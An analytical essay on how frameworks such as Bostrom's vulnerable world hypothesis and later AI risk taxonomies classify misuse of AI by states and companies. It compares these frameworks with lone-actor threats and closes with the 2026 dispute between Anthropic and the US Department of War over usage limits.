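# State and corporate misuse of AI that is not easy destruction

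## Two ways to classify harm from AI

Governments and large companies can use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch populations, build weapons, steer opinion and hold on to power. People who study the risks of AI generally classify these uses as misuse, which means the intentional use of AI to cause harm. This category is broad enough to include both a state that runs face recognition on street cameras to track its critics and a lone attacker who gets an AI system's help with a weapon that almost anyone could make at home.

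*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, classifies dangerous technologies by how many actors could do catastrophic damage and what their motives would be. These criteria separate the two cases. The home-made weapon is dangerous because a vast number of people could build one and a few of them would want to use it. Few actors have the means of a state, and a government that tracks its critics usually has the ordinary motive of staying in power. The lone attacker belongs to the class Bostrom nicknames "easy nukes", while the state, if it fits his scheme at all, belongs with powerful actors who have incentives to do harm.

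### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts mostly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought that this left too much out and added a third category, structural risk. They define an accident as harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by people with malicious motives, such as those who fake a video to cause political disruption or send a small drone to find and bomb a target. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives and relations among actors, and it can arise even if no one misuses the technology and it works as intended.

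Their example is the railways before the First World War. European armies mobilized by train, and the interlocking schedules forced governments to decide fast and to call up everything or nothing. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading of the war's origins, the schedules helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

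The categories can be separated by asking how much the danger would fall if one person behaved differently, for example if a malicious user lost the motive or access, or an engineer took more care. If it would fall a good deal, misuse or accident describes it well. If it would stay about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures, the risk is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set the snow moving.

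Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. AI might help a state find missiles and submarines that used to be safe from it, and the owners of those weapons might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if they did not want war. The fighting that followed need not involve any AI. They leave open how plausible this scenario is. Other structural risks they name are monopoly, if AI favours big companies, and the erosion of privacy, if AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

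The privacy example shows that the same harm can fall under different headings. A population can lose its privacy because many firms each pursue ordinary business, or because a police ministry set out to take it away, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that such outcomes can also be malicious. A single event can also fall under two headings. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. These incentives led to the technical failure that immediately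 caused the crash.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as the unethical use of AI. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it a little more strictly as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", so they exclude accidents and incompetent use. Most people would call it unethical for a company to sell a product it knows will hurt some of its customers. But the company's aim is profit and the injury is a side effect, so this is a borderline case at best under the stricter definition.

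A state that persecutes people with AI is a much less borderline case. Anderljung and Hazell list repressive surveillance by authoritarian governments among their main examples, citing the Chinese government's use of face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghur population of Xinjiang. They also concede that "harmful" is a value-laden word, which makes misuse a political concept, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognize as harm. Governments seldom accept that their own programmes are harmful, so people still dispute whose account of the intention should count.

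### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom has a different worry, about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, and no ball can be put back because nobody can un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

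The vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional claim about the urn. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

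- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems among states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
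- Motives are diverse. Many actors, among them states, pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, for something that comes in degrees and also exists inside countries. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and he argues that such failures could matter far more if individuals became able to cause much greater destruction.

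"Devastation" means a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over ten years. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom notes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

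Bostrom sets the bar for harm very high, though well short of extinction. He thinks protection would require leaving the default condition, which would mean much more surveillance and much stronger institutions above the state, and he wanted a harm grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to both. He treats the hypothesis as open, but adds that on present evidence nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

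He then distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable, each with a thought experiment.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that it had instead been enough to send an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city, and hundreds of people acting independently would together have ruined civilization.

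In this type, the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be for the world to count as vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, the world might not count as vulnerable, because most cities would probably survive. It would count if the same amount of work could produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

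A Type-2a vulnerability exists at a level of technology where powerful actors can do civilization-devastating harm and, in the default condition, face incentives to do it. These actors are typically states, perhaps along with a few especially powerful non-state actors. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers acquired weapons that the other side could not be sure of destroying, above all missiles on submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. In that world, whoever struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, and mutual fear alone could have started a war. He names swarms of killer drones and AI among the technologies that might one day create such a situation.

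In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and together they cause devastation that none of them could cause alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so that the same kind of everyday emissions would raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery, by default, causes inadvertent devastation. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment that physicists had judged safe starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. He considers this outcome extraordinarily unlikely, but points out that experts do make such calculation errors. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6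 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

That definition uses "inadvertent" narrowly. The disaster must come from bad luck, so that even well-coordinated actors would have judged the technology worth using. Bostrom tests this on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Suppose its leaders had known of a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. Although nobody in this scenario intends the disaster, Bostrom says that it fits Type-2a in this respect, because the strategic situation gave powerful actors an incentive to run the risk.

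### What each classification sorts by

As the Manhattan Project case shows, the types in Bostrom's typology differ mainly in how many actors could do the damage and what would lead them to act. Whether anyone wanted the harm is often irrelevant.

| Type | Who can do the damage | What would move them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whoever first uses the technology | Its expected benefits; the danger is hidden |
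| 1 | Very many individuals or small groups | Rare motives, such as ideological hatred, nihilism or delusion |
| 2a | A few states, perhaps some powerful non-state actors | Incentives that would sway normally motivated actors in that position, such as fear of being struck first |
| 2b | A great many actors, each doing slight damage | Incentives with wide appeal, such as money and convenience |

The risk depends on both how many actors can cause the harm and how likely each is to choose to. Bostrom argues that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of actors with that ability would be no great cause for alarm. The danger comes from incentives that would lead a normal government to strike. In Type-1 cases, the danger comes from the number of people able to destroy a city, because if enough people can, someone will, even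 though almost nobody wants to.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify harm by the kind of cause, and anyone who applies the intention-based definition of misuse must ask whether somebody meant the harm. The answer often doesn't indicate which of Bostrom's types the harm belongs to. The two schemes roughly correspond for three of the examples, since the strangelet disaster looks like an accident, the home-made bomb like misuse and runaway warming like structural harm. They don't correspond as well for Type-2a. A government that launches a first strike does so deliberately, which sounds like misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the pressure behind the decision as structural. Bostrom's own example of how AI might produce a real Type-2a vulnerability involves no wish to harm. In a race to build machine superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before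 it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. A resulting catastrophe would look like an accident with a structural cause, similar to the Uber crash but far larger.

The schemes also differ in that one classifies misuse, which is an act by a person or organization, while the other classifies vulnerabilities, which are conditions of the world at some level of technology. A vulnerability can exist before any misuse occurs. The easy bomb, for example, makes the world vulnerable from the day someone discovers it. A surveillance programme is therefore not itself a Type-2a vulnerability, although it might be evidence of one if it showed that powerful actors had both the means to cause devastation and a reason to use them.

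The two classifications also differ in scale. Misuse has no minimum size, so even one humiliating fake image of a person qualifies, whereas Bostrom's types begin at 1.2 billion deaths or an equivalent disaster. Much serious wrongdoing by states and companies is clearly misuse but falls far below that threshold.

### How later schemes divide misuse

Misuse covers the actions of both secret police and lone bombers, so later writers have tended to divide it into smaller categories, but they have not agreed on how.

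*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harm from AI by actor, using a decision tree about accountability. The tree has five questions: whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, and whether its creators expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and were primarily state actors. Harm that non-state creators intend, such as terrorism, is classed as "criminal weaponization", while harm that state creators intend is classed as "state weaponization", which covers AI in war, civil war and law enforcement. The lone attacker and the state that hunts its critics therefore get separate categories, much as they do in Bostrom's classification, but *TASRA* separates them by legal status rather than by how many actors have the means.

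The tree handles companies less neatly. Harm that creators anticipate but do not intend is "willful indifference". Critch and Russell illustrate it with an invented company whose automated testing system finds that it can win users by causing them to create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but outside auditors cannot make sense of the system and find no fault, and the company keeps growing. A company that did intend harm would fall under "criminal weaponization" with terrorists, because the last question separates only state actors from everyone else. The focus on creators also makes some cases awkward to classify. When a police force buys its tracking software from a private vendor that cares only about sales, the questions about the vendor lead to willful indifference, but the police fit the description of state weaponization, which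 covers AI that states deploy.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies risks by the kind of harm. Its database, updated since publication, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. Three of these cover most of the harm that states and powerful companies might do with AI. Subdomain 4.1 covers large-scale disinformation, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda intended to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. Both belong to the domain "Malicious actors & misuse". Subdomain 6.1, which covers the centralization of power and unfair distribution of benefits, belongs to a separate domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

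This arrangement separates the two opening examples, placing the tracked critics in 4.1 and the home-made weapon in 4.2. But 4.2 also contains lethal autonomous weapons, so it covers both a national army and a lone poisoner. The placement of 6.1 matters more for the subject of powerful actors. Its description is about power and resources collecting in the hands of those who own or can use powerful AI systems, and it does not mention anyone planning this. A ruler who deliberately used AI to make his position unassailable would fit 6.1 by result and the misuse domain by intent. Slattery and colleagues allow for this overlap, since their domains are not mutually exclusive.

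They also sort the same risks by cause, and their test of intention is looser than Anderljung and Hazell's. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The harm done by the indifferent company, which foresees the damage and carries on for profit, would seem to count as intentional even though it is only a side effect. By their count, existing frameworks present 35% of risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and the rest without specifying intent.

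The separate entry for power has been useful in letting researchers ask about power by itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on the 24 subdomains, held over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Assuming that governments and organizations carry on as now, those who rated weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm gave an average 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. Those who rated the centralization of power gave an average of 18.0%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (15.1 to 27.5 and 12.1 to 24.8), so the difference between the two means little. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

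Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of opinion. They are also not estimates of devastation in Bostrom's sense, because "catastrophic" here began at one million deaths, less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, or 100 billion dollars of losses. The scale also counted harms that can't be measured in deaths or money, such as authoritarian lock-in, so some experts may have had a lasting dictatorship in mind when they answered and others a financial crash.

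Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, also separate concentrated power from misuse. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risk. They name nation states and corporations among those who misuse AI, and discuss autonomous weapons under that heading. They place concentrated power under systemic risk, among threats that no single actor intended. This classification suits a market that drifts towards monopoly, but it suits a planned seizure of power rather badly.

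In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, classified misuse by its goal, treating misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power as separate dangers. The lone attacker goes under destruction, and a state that uses AI to crush its critics goes under power, which is close to how Bostrom separates the two. Deliberate grabs for power also count as misuse again. A case can still fit both goals even when it is clear how many actors could carry it out. For example, a war of conquest fought with AI weapons would be both an act of destruction and a bid for power, but only a few actors could wage it.

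## Why misuse by powerful actors is not easy destruction

Under Bostrom's definition, a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability only if it meets three conditions. Individuals or small groups must be able to use it, each use must be destructive enough given how easy it is, and the danger must come from the apocalyptic residual rather than from people with ordinary motives. National surveillance systems, state weapons programmes and state influence campaigns each fail at least two of these conditions, however much harm they do.

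### How ease trades against destructiveness

Whether a technology is easy enough to be a Type-1 danger depends on how much damage one use does. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" case, five people spend a year making one small nuclear bomb. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" case, the same effort produces a pathogen that kills billions.

If nuclear weapons were moderately easy to make, a well-funded terrorist group, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would have been much more dangerous than it was, but probably not dangerous enough to devastate civilization. If biological weapons capable of destroying civilization were moderately easy to make, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Both groups tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, and a single successful attack with such a biological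 weapon would be enough to destroy civilization.

In the bio-doom scenario, one successful attack would be enough to devastate civilization. With easy nukes it would take hundreds, which no single attacker could manage, because getting that many bombs into cities without being caught would be very hard even if each bomb were simple to make. The world would still be vulnerable, because hundreds of separate attackers could do it without coordinating. A state's power to do harm, by contrast, comes from getting thousands of people to work together on one plan.

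### Three state programmes against the definition

One person can now build much of a national surveillance system, but a small group still can't run one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant whose account the company banned for misusing its Claude models. The consultant engineered a system for Mali's state intelligence service covering about 25 million SIM cards. Software like this is useful only with data from mobile operators and state registers, and with security forces to act on the results. Getting all of these more or less requires control of a state.

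Surveillance also fails the condition of destructiveness. A government can ruin many lives by using it to find and jail critics, but tracking people does not by itself devastate civilization. Bostrom does imagine several regimes that together reach his threshold by each killing large numbers of their own people. He treats this as a special case of Type-2a, because the rulers would be killing to keep power or gain resources.

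Influence campaigns come closer to being easy, since one operator with a chatbot can write posts for hundreds of fake accounts. But most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, and the widest real reach came where state media carried the material on radio and television. Anthropic often shut operations down before they could build an audience, so its cases may understate what small operators could achieve. Even a successful campaign could devastate civilization only if the people it persuaded, or their governments, then did something far more destructive.

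A state weapons programme can be destructive enough to devastate civilization, but it does not meet the condition of ease. In 1986 the two superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, which Bostrom considers more than enough. Small teams can now do some of the work of developing weapons. Anthropic describes Russian freelancers who used Claude to write control software for a swarm of explosive drones and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. But a swarm that could devastate civilization would still need factories, explosives and people to launch it.

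All three programmes fail the condition about motive. Governments run them to stay in power, weaken rivals or win wars, and a ruler who destroyed civilization would usually lose what he was trying to keep. A ruler, like anyone else, could still belong to the apocalyptic residual. How worrying this is depends on how many rulers have the means to destroy civilization.

### Few actors and many

Suppose N actors can carry out a devastating attack, and each independently has a chance p of doing so over some period. The chance that none attacks is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

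| Who is able to attack | N | p | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with rare motives | 1,000,000 | one in a million | about 63% |
| States with equally rare motives | 9 | one in a million | about 0.0009% |
| States with an incentive that moves ordinary leaders | 9 | 5% | about 37% |

These numbers are only illustrations. Nine is the number of states with nuclear weapons, but nobody has measured p for people or governments. Bostrom does find it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat of punishment.

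With a million capable people, the average number of attackers is one, and there is a 37% chance that there are none. If only nine actors have the ability and their motives are just as rare, the danger almost disappears. In the last row, the chance of an attack is about 40,000 times higher than in the row above, although no new actor has gained the ability. The only change is that ordinary leaders have a reason to attack, such as fear of being struck first. The million individuals illustrate a Type-1 danger, and the nine states with an incentive illustrate what Bostrom classes as Type-2a.

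The formula assumes that actors decide independently, which is a bad assumption for rival states. If each of the nine states still has a 5% chance of attacking, but a single crisis would lead either all of them or none of them to attack, the chance of at least one attack is only 5%. If instead the first attack always prevented the others, the chance would be 45%, which is nine times 5%. The same figure for each state is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 45% overall. Each state's chance of attacking would also change over time. A government that expects its rival to strike has more reason to strike first, and the rival can reason the same way, so the chance could rise quickly on both sides.

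Individuals don't act fully independently either. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack on a city would give other people the idea, which would make a Type-1 danger worse after the first attack.

Counting nine states as nine actors also leaves out the individuals within them who could launch a weapon. Bostrom cites a claim by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg that for much of the Cold War, American leaders had delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down. More officers had the physical ability to launch than had the authority. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. If 1,000 officers around the world could each start a nuclear war alone, and one in a million would, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 0.1%. That is more than a hundred times the figure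 for nine states but far below the 63% for a million people, so delegation makes nuclear weapons more dangerous without making them easy nukes.

### When a capability spreads

A harder case is a capability that begins with a few powerful actors and then spreads, as Bostrom expects some dangerous technologies to do. At first, these technologies might need special equipment and expert users, perhaps only the staff of one kind of laboratory, and it might take several years before an average person could master them.

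Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies, though Bostrom thinks it would have taken only a year or two longer without them. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was known to have had one.

AI-assisted hacking has spread much faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out attacks with little human help. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to people acting alone. Anyone can download free software that reproduces much of the system. Anthropic concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individual operators. In one of its examples, a single French-speaking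 activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, mostly in Europe, and broke into at least 14.

This is good evidence that small actors can now do work that used to take a team, but weaker evidence that they can do what states can do. The cases come from one company's models, and Anthropic chose the most notable ones. None of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique. Anthropic also warns that more autonomous AI does not necessarily mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the main finding as state hackers losing their skill advantage over lone criminals. But states also have territory, armies and legal power over companies, which AI does not give to a criminal.

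The economist Robin Hanson also questioned whether small groups are becoming more destructive at all in a 2018 blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that bombs, germs and hacking let small groups do ever more damage, as many people in technology were warning. He added a comment by Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

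AI could change this, because it can do some of the work of a support team. In Anthropic's cyber cases so far, AI has replaced teams of programmers and analysts, and the damage has mostly been stolen data and extortion. These cases therefore aren't the series that Hanson asked for, although he expressed his doubt well before AI systems could do such work.

Labour and skill are not always the main obstacle. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than 20 billion in 2023 dollars, so energy was not the main expense. He also recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought someone who already had the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. But nobody knows an easy way to produce plutonium, and states control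 who gets it. An AI system that gave everyone a weapons designer's skills would therefore not, on its own, make nuclear weapons easy to build.

Nielsen calls methods that are simple, easy to carry out and immensely destructive "recipes for ruin". He argues that whether such recipes exist depends on accidents of history as well as on physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it. His "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable. If that is right, AI could spread to everyone without creating a Type-1 vulnerability, because there would be no recipe for them to use.

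We can roughly estimate how many people would need access to a recipe, if one exists, before the world became vulnerable, again assuming that one capable person in a million would use it. If one success is enough, as in bio-doom, the chance of at least one attack passes 95% once about three million people have the ability. If devastation would take 300 destroyed cities, about 300 million people would need the ability for the expected number of attacks to reach 300. A capability that began with a state would become a Type-1 danger somewhere around these numbers, and only if it remained as destructive outside the state's control.

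The one-in-a-million rate is uncertain, and it probably falls as the weapon gets more destructive. Bostrom points out that far more people are willing to hack a city's computers than to use a nuclear weapon on it. The hackers Anthropic described mostly wanted money, secrets or political effect, so it would be a mistake to assume that every one of them would also release a deadly pathogen.

Biology is the most plausible route from a state programme to a Type-1 danger, because a successful pathogen could spread from a single release. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of meaningfully helping an expert with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones. It also found that researchers with links to states had used Claude in work on dangerous viruses, though it does not claim they intended harm. If a state laboratory made a pathogen as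 bad as the one in bio-doom, the state's own use of it would still be the act of a powerful actor. If the method leaked, the Type-1 danger would come from everyone else who then had it, and could be large even if the state never meant to use the pathogen. Bostrom imagines a similar spread of knowledge, in which a blogger explains, within days of a leading laboratory's publication, how anybody could use its result for mass destruction.

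Surveillance can spread just as widely without becoming a Type-1 danger. The French-speaking activist also built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. If a million people could build such a site, some almost certainly would, and their victims might suffer badly. But the formula gives only the chance that somebody acts, not how much harm the act does. One such site does not devastate civilization, and there is no obvious number of them that would.

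The motives also differ. People who spy on others are usually jealous partners, employers, political opponents or firms with something to sell, and they need not want to destroy civilization. Harm that very many people do for such ordinary reasons looks more like Type-2b, where small acts add up, but it would count as Type-2b only if the combined loss of privacy led to devastation on Bostrom's scale.

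## When a government or company counts as misusing AI

State surveillance falls outside Bostrom's Type-1 class partly because its motives are ordinary, and those motives also make it hard to say whether it is misuse. A ruler can use surveillance to stay in power, and a company can sell him the software, without either wanting anyone to suffer. Most definitions of misuse depend on intent, but people use "intent" for at least four different attitudes to harm.

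### Four meanings of intent

Suppose a city connects face recognition to the cameras in its metro stations, and innocent people go to jail as a result. The officials in charge might have had any of these attitudes:

- Harm as a goal. They hate a minority and use the cameras to get its members arrested. The suffering is what they are after.
- Harm as a means. The mayor wants to win the next election and uses the cameras to find and jail opposition organizers. He would be just as happy if they gave up politics by themselves.
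- Foreseen harm. The police want to catch thieves. They know from tests that the system often picks out the wrong person, but they use it anyway because it is cheap and produces arrests.
- Neglect. The police want to catch thieves and have never tested the system. A week's trial would have shown them the problem.

One test of whether a harm is a means or only foreseen is whether the plan would fail without it. The mayor's plan would fail if the organizers stayed free, but the police who knew about the errors would be glad if the errors stopped.

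Criminal law draws similar lines. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state laws, separates acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. People act purposely when harm is their goal or their means to it. If they foresee harm but don't intend it, they act knowingly when they are practically certain it will happen, and recklessly when they consciously run a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. This distinction matters for AI because developers and buyers often know only that a system might do damage.

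The classifications of AI risk cover different parts of this range.

| Classification | Harm as a goal | Harm as a means | Foreseen harm | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and Hazell: misuse is intentional use to achieve harmful outcomes | Yes | Yes | Borderline at best | No |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: misuse is unethical use | Yes | Yes | Usually | Arguably |
| Slattery and colleagues: a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
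| Critch and Russell: separate types for different attitudes of the creators | Weaponization | Weaponization | Wilful indifference | "Worse than expected" |

These definitions all count harm as intended when it is a goal or a means to one. A government that detains members of a minority to keep control of a region therefore intends the harm, even if its leaders feel no hatred, because the plan only works if the people are detained. The definitions differ on harm that is only foreseen and harm that results from neglect, and a good deal of corporate wrongdoing falls into those two categories.

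Intent is also hard to prove. Outsiders have to infer it from memos, emails and public statements written by people who had reasons to make themselves look good. A definition that leaves out neglect gives officials and executives a reason not to test their systems, because it is easier to claim they didn't know about a problem if nobody checked for it.

### Whether a lawful use can be misuse

Governments, unlike private users, can defend their conduct by making it legal. In October 2018 the regional authorities in Xinjiang amended their rules on "de-extremification" to provide for internment centres that they were already running. If legality ruled out misuse, a state that controls its legislature could exempt any use of AI by passing a law. None of the definitions in the table mentions legality.

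Legality deserves more weight in a democracy, where voters can remove lawmakers and independent courts can overrule them. But even there the law can permit things that lawmakers never considered. According to Freedom Bunker, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that its analysts had searched Americans' smartphone location data without a warrant in five investigations over two and a half years. The agency held that it needed no warrant because it had bought the data commercially.

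In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out over whether it was enough to require that military uses of AI be lawful, and over who should set any further limits.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the break between Anthropic and the defence department. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was already looser than its commercial policy, and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons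 that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do. The Department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. While they were in force, it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret facility clearance.

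In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and told him that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that many other vendors had never raised them.

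Hegseth then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise sensitive government systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the label marked it as a threat.

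Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two statutes.

Anthropic had given two different kinds of reason for its limits. In his emails to the Department, Amodei argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough. It might make a grave mistake if it controlled weapons, and it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Such failures would be accidents in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but if the Department had read the warnings and gone ahead, it would at least have foreseen the risk.

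But Anthropic also argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", and in his January essay Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies. Making the model more reliable would not resolve this objection, because it applies to surveillance that works as its operators intend.

**The government's case.** The Department's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while Congress writes the laws and the courts enforce them. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. The company's future investors may not be able to either. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column on the company's planned share offering, describes a structure that leaves public shareholders no voice in how the company is run.

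If such a company can forbid a lawful military use, it holds some of the power of government without the accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier used the same power to stop its software from helping defend an ally that the supplier's owner disliked.

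The Department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could sensibly depend on that in battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks the supplier of a mission-critical system creates serious uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

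The Department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By the Department's account, the only remaining question was whether a vendor should have the final say.

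These arguments are powerful against a company that wants to direct military operations, but weaker against one that declines to sell its product for a particular purpose, since the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In March, Lin wrote that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if the chain of command was the concern (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). She later found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

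Parnell's assurance doesn't settle much either. If the Department wanted neither use, it would have lost little by saying so in the contract, though this would have set a precedent for other vendors. An "all lawful uses" clause also lets the Department decide first what is lawful, and judges never review much of what an intelligence agency does. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency searched location data, presumably believing that this was lawful.

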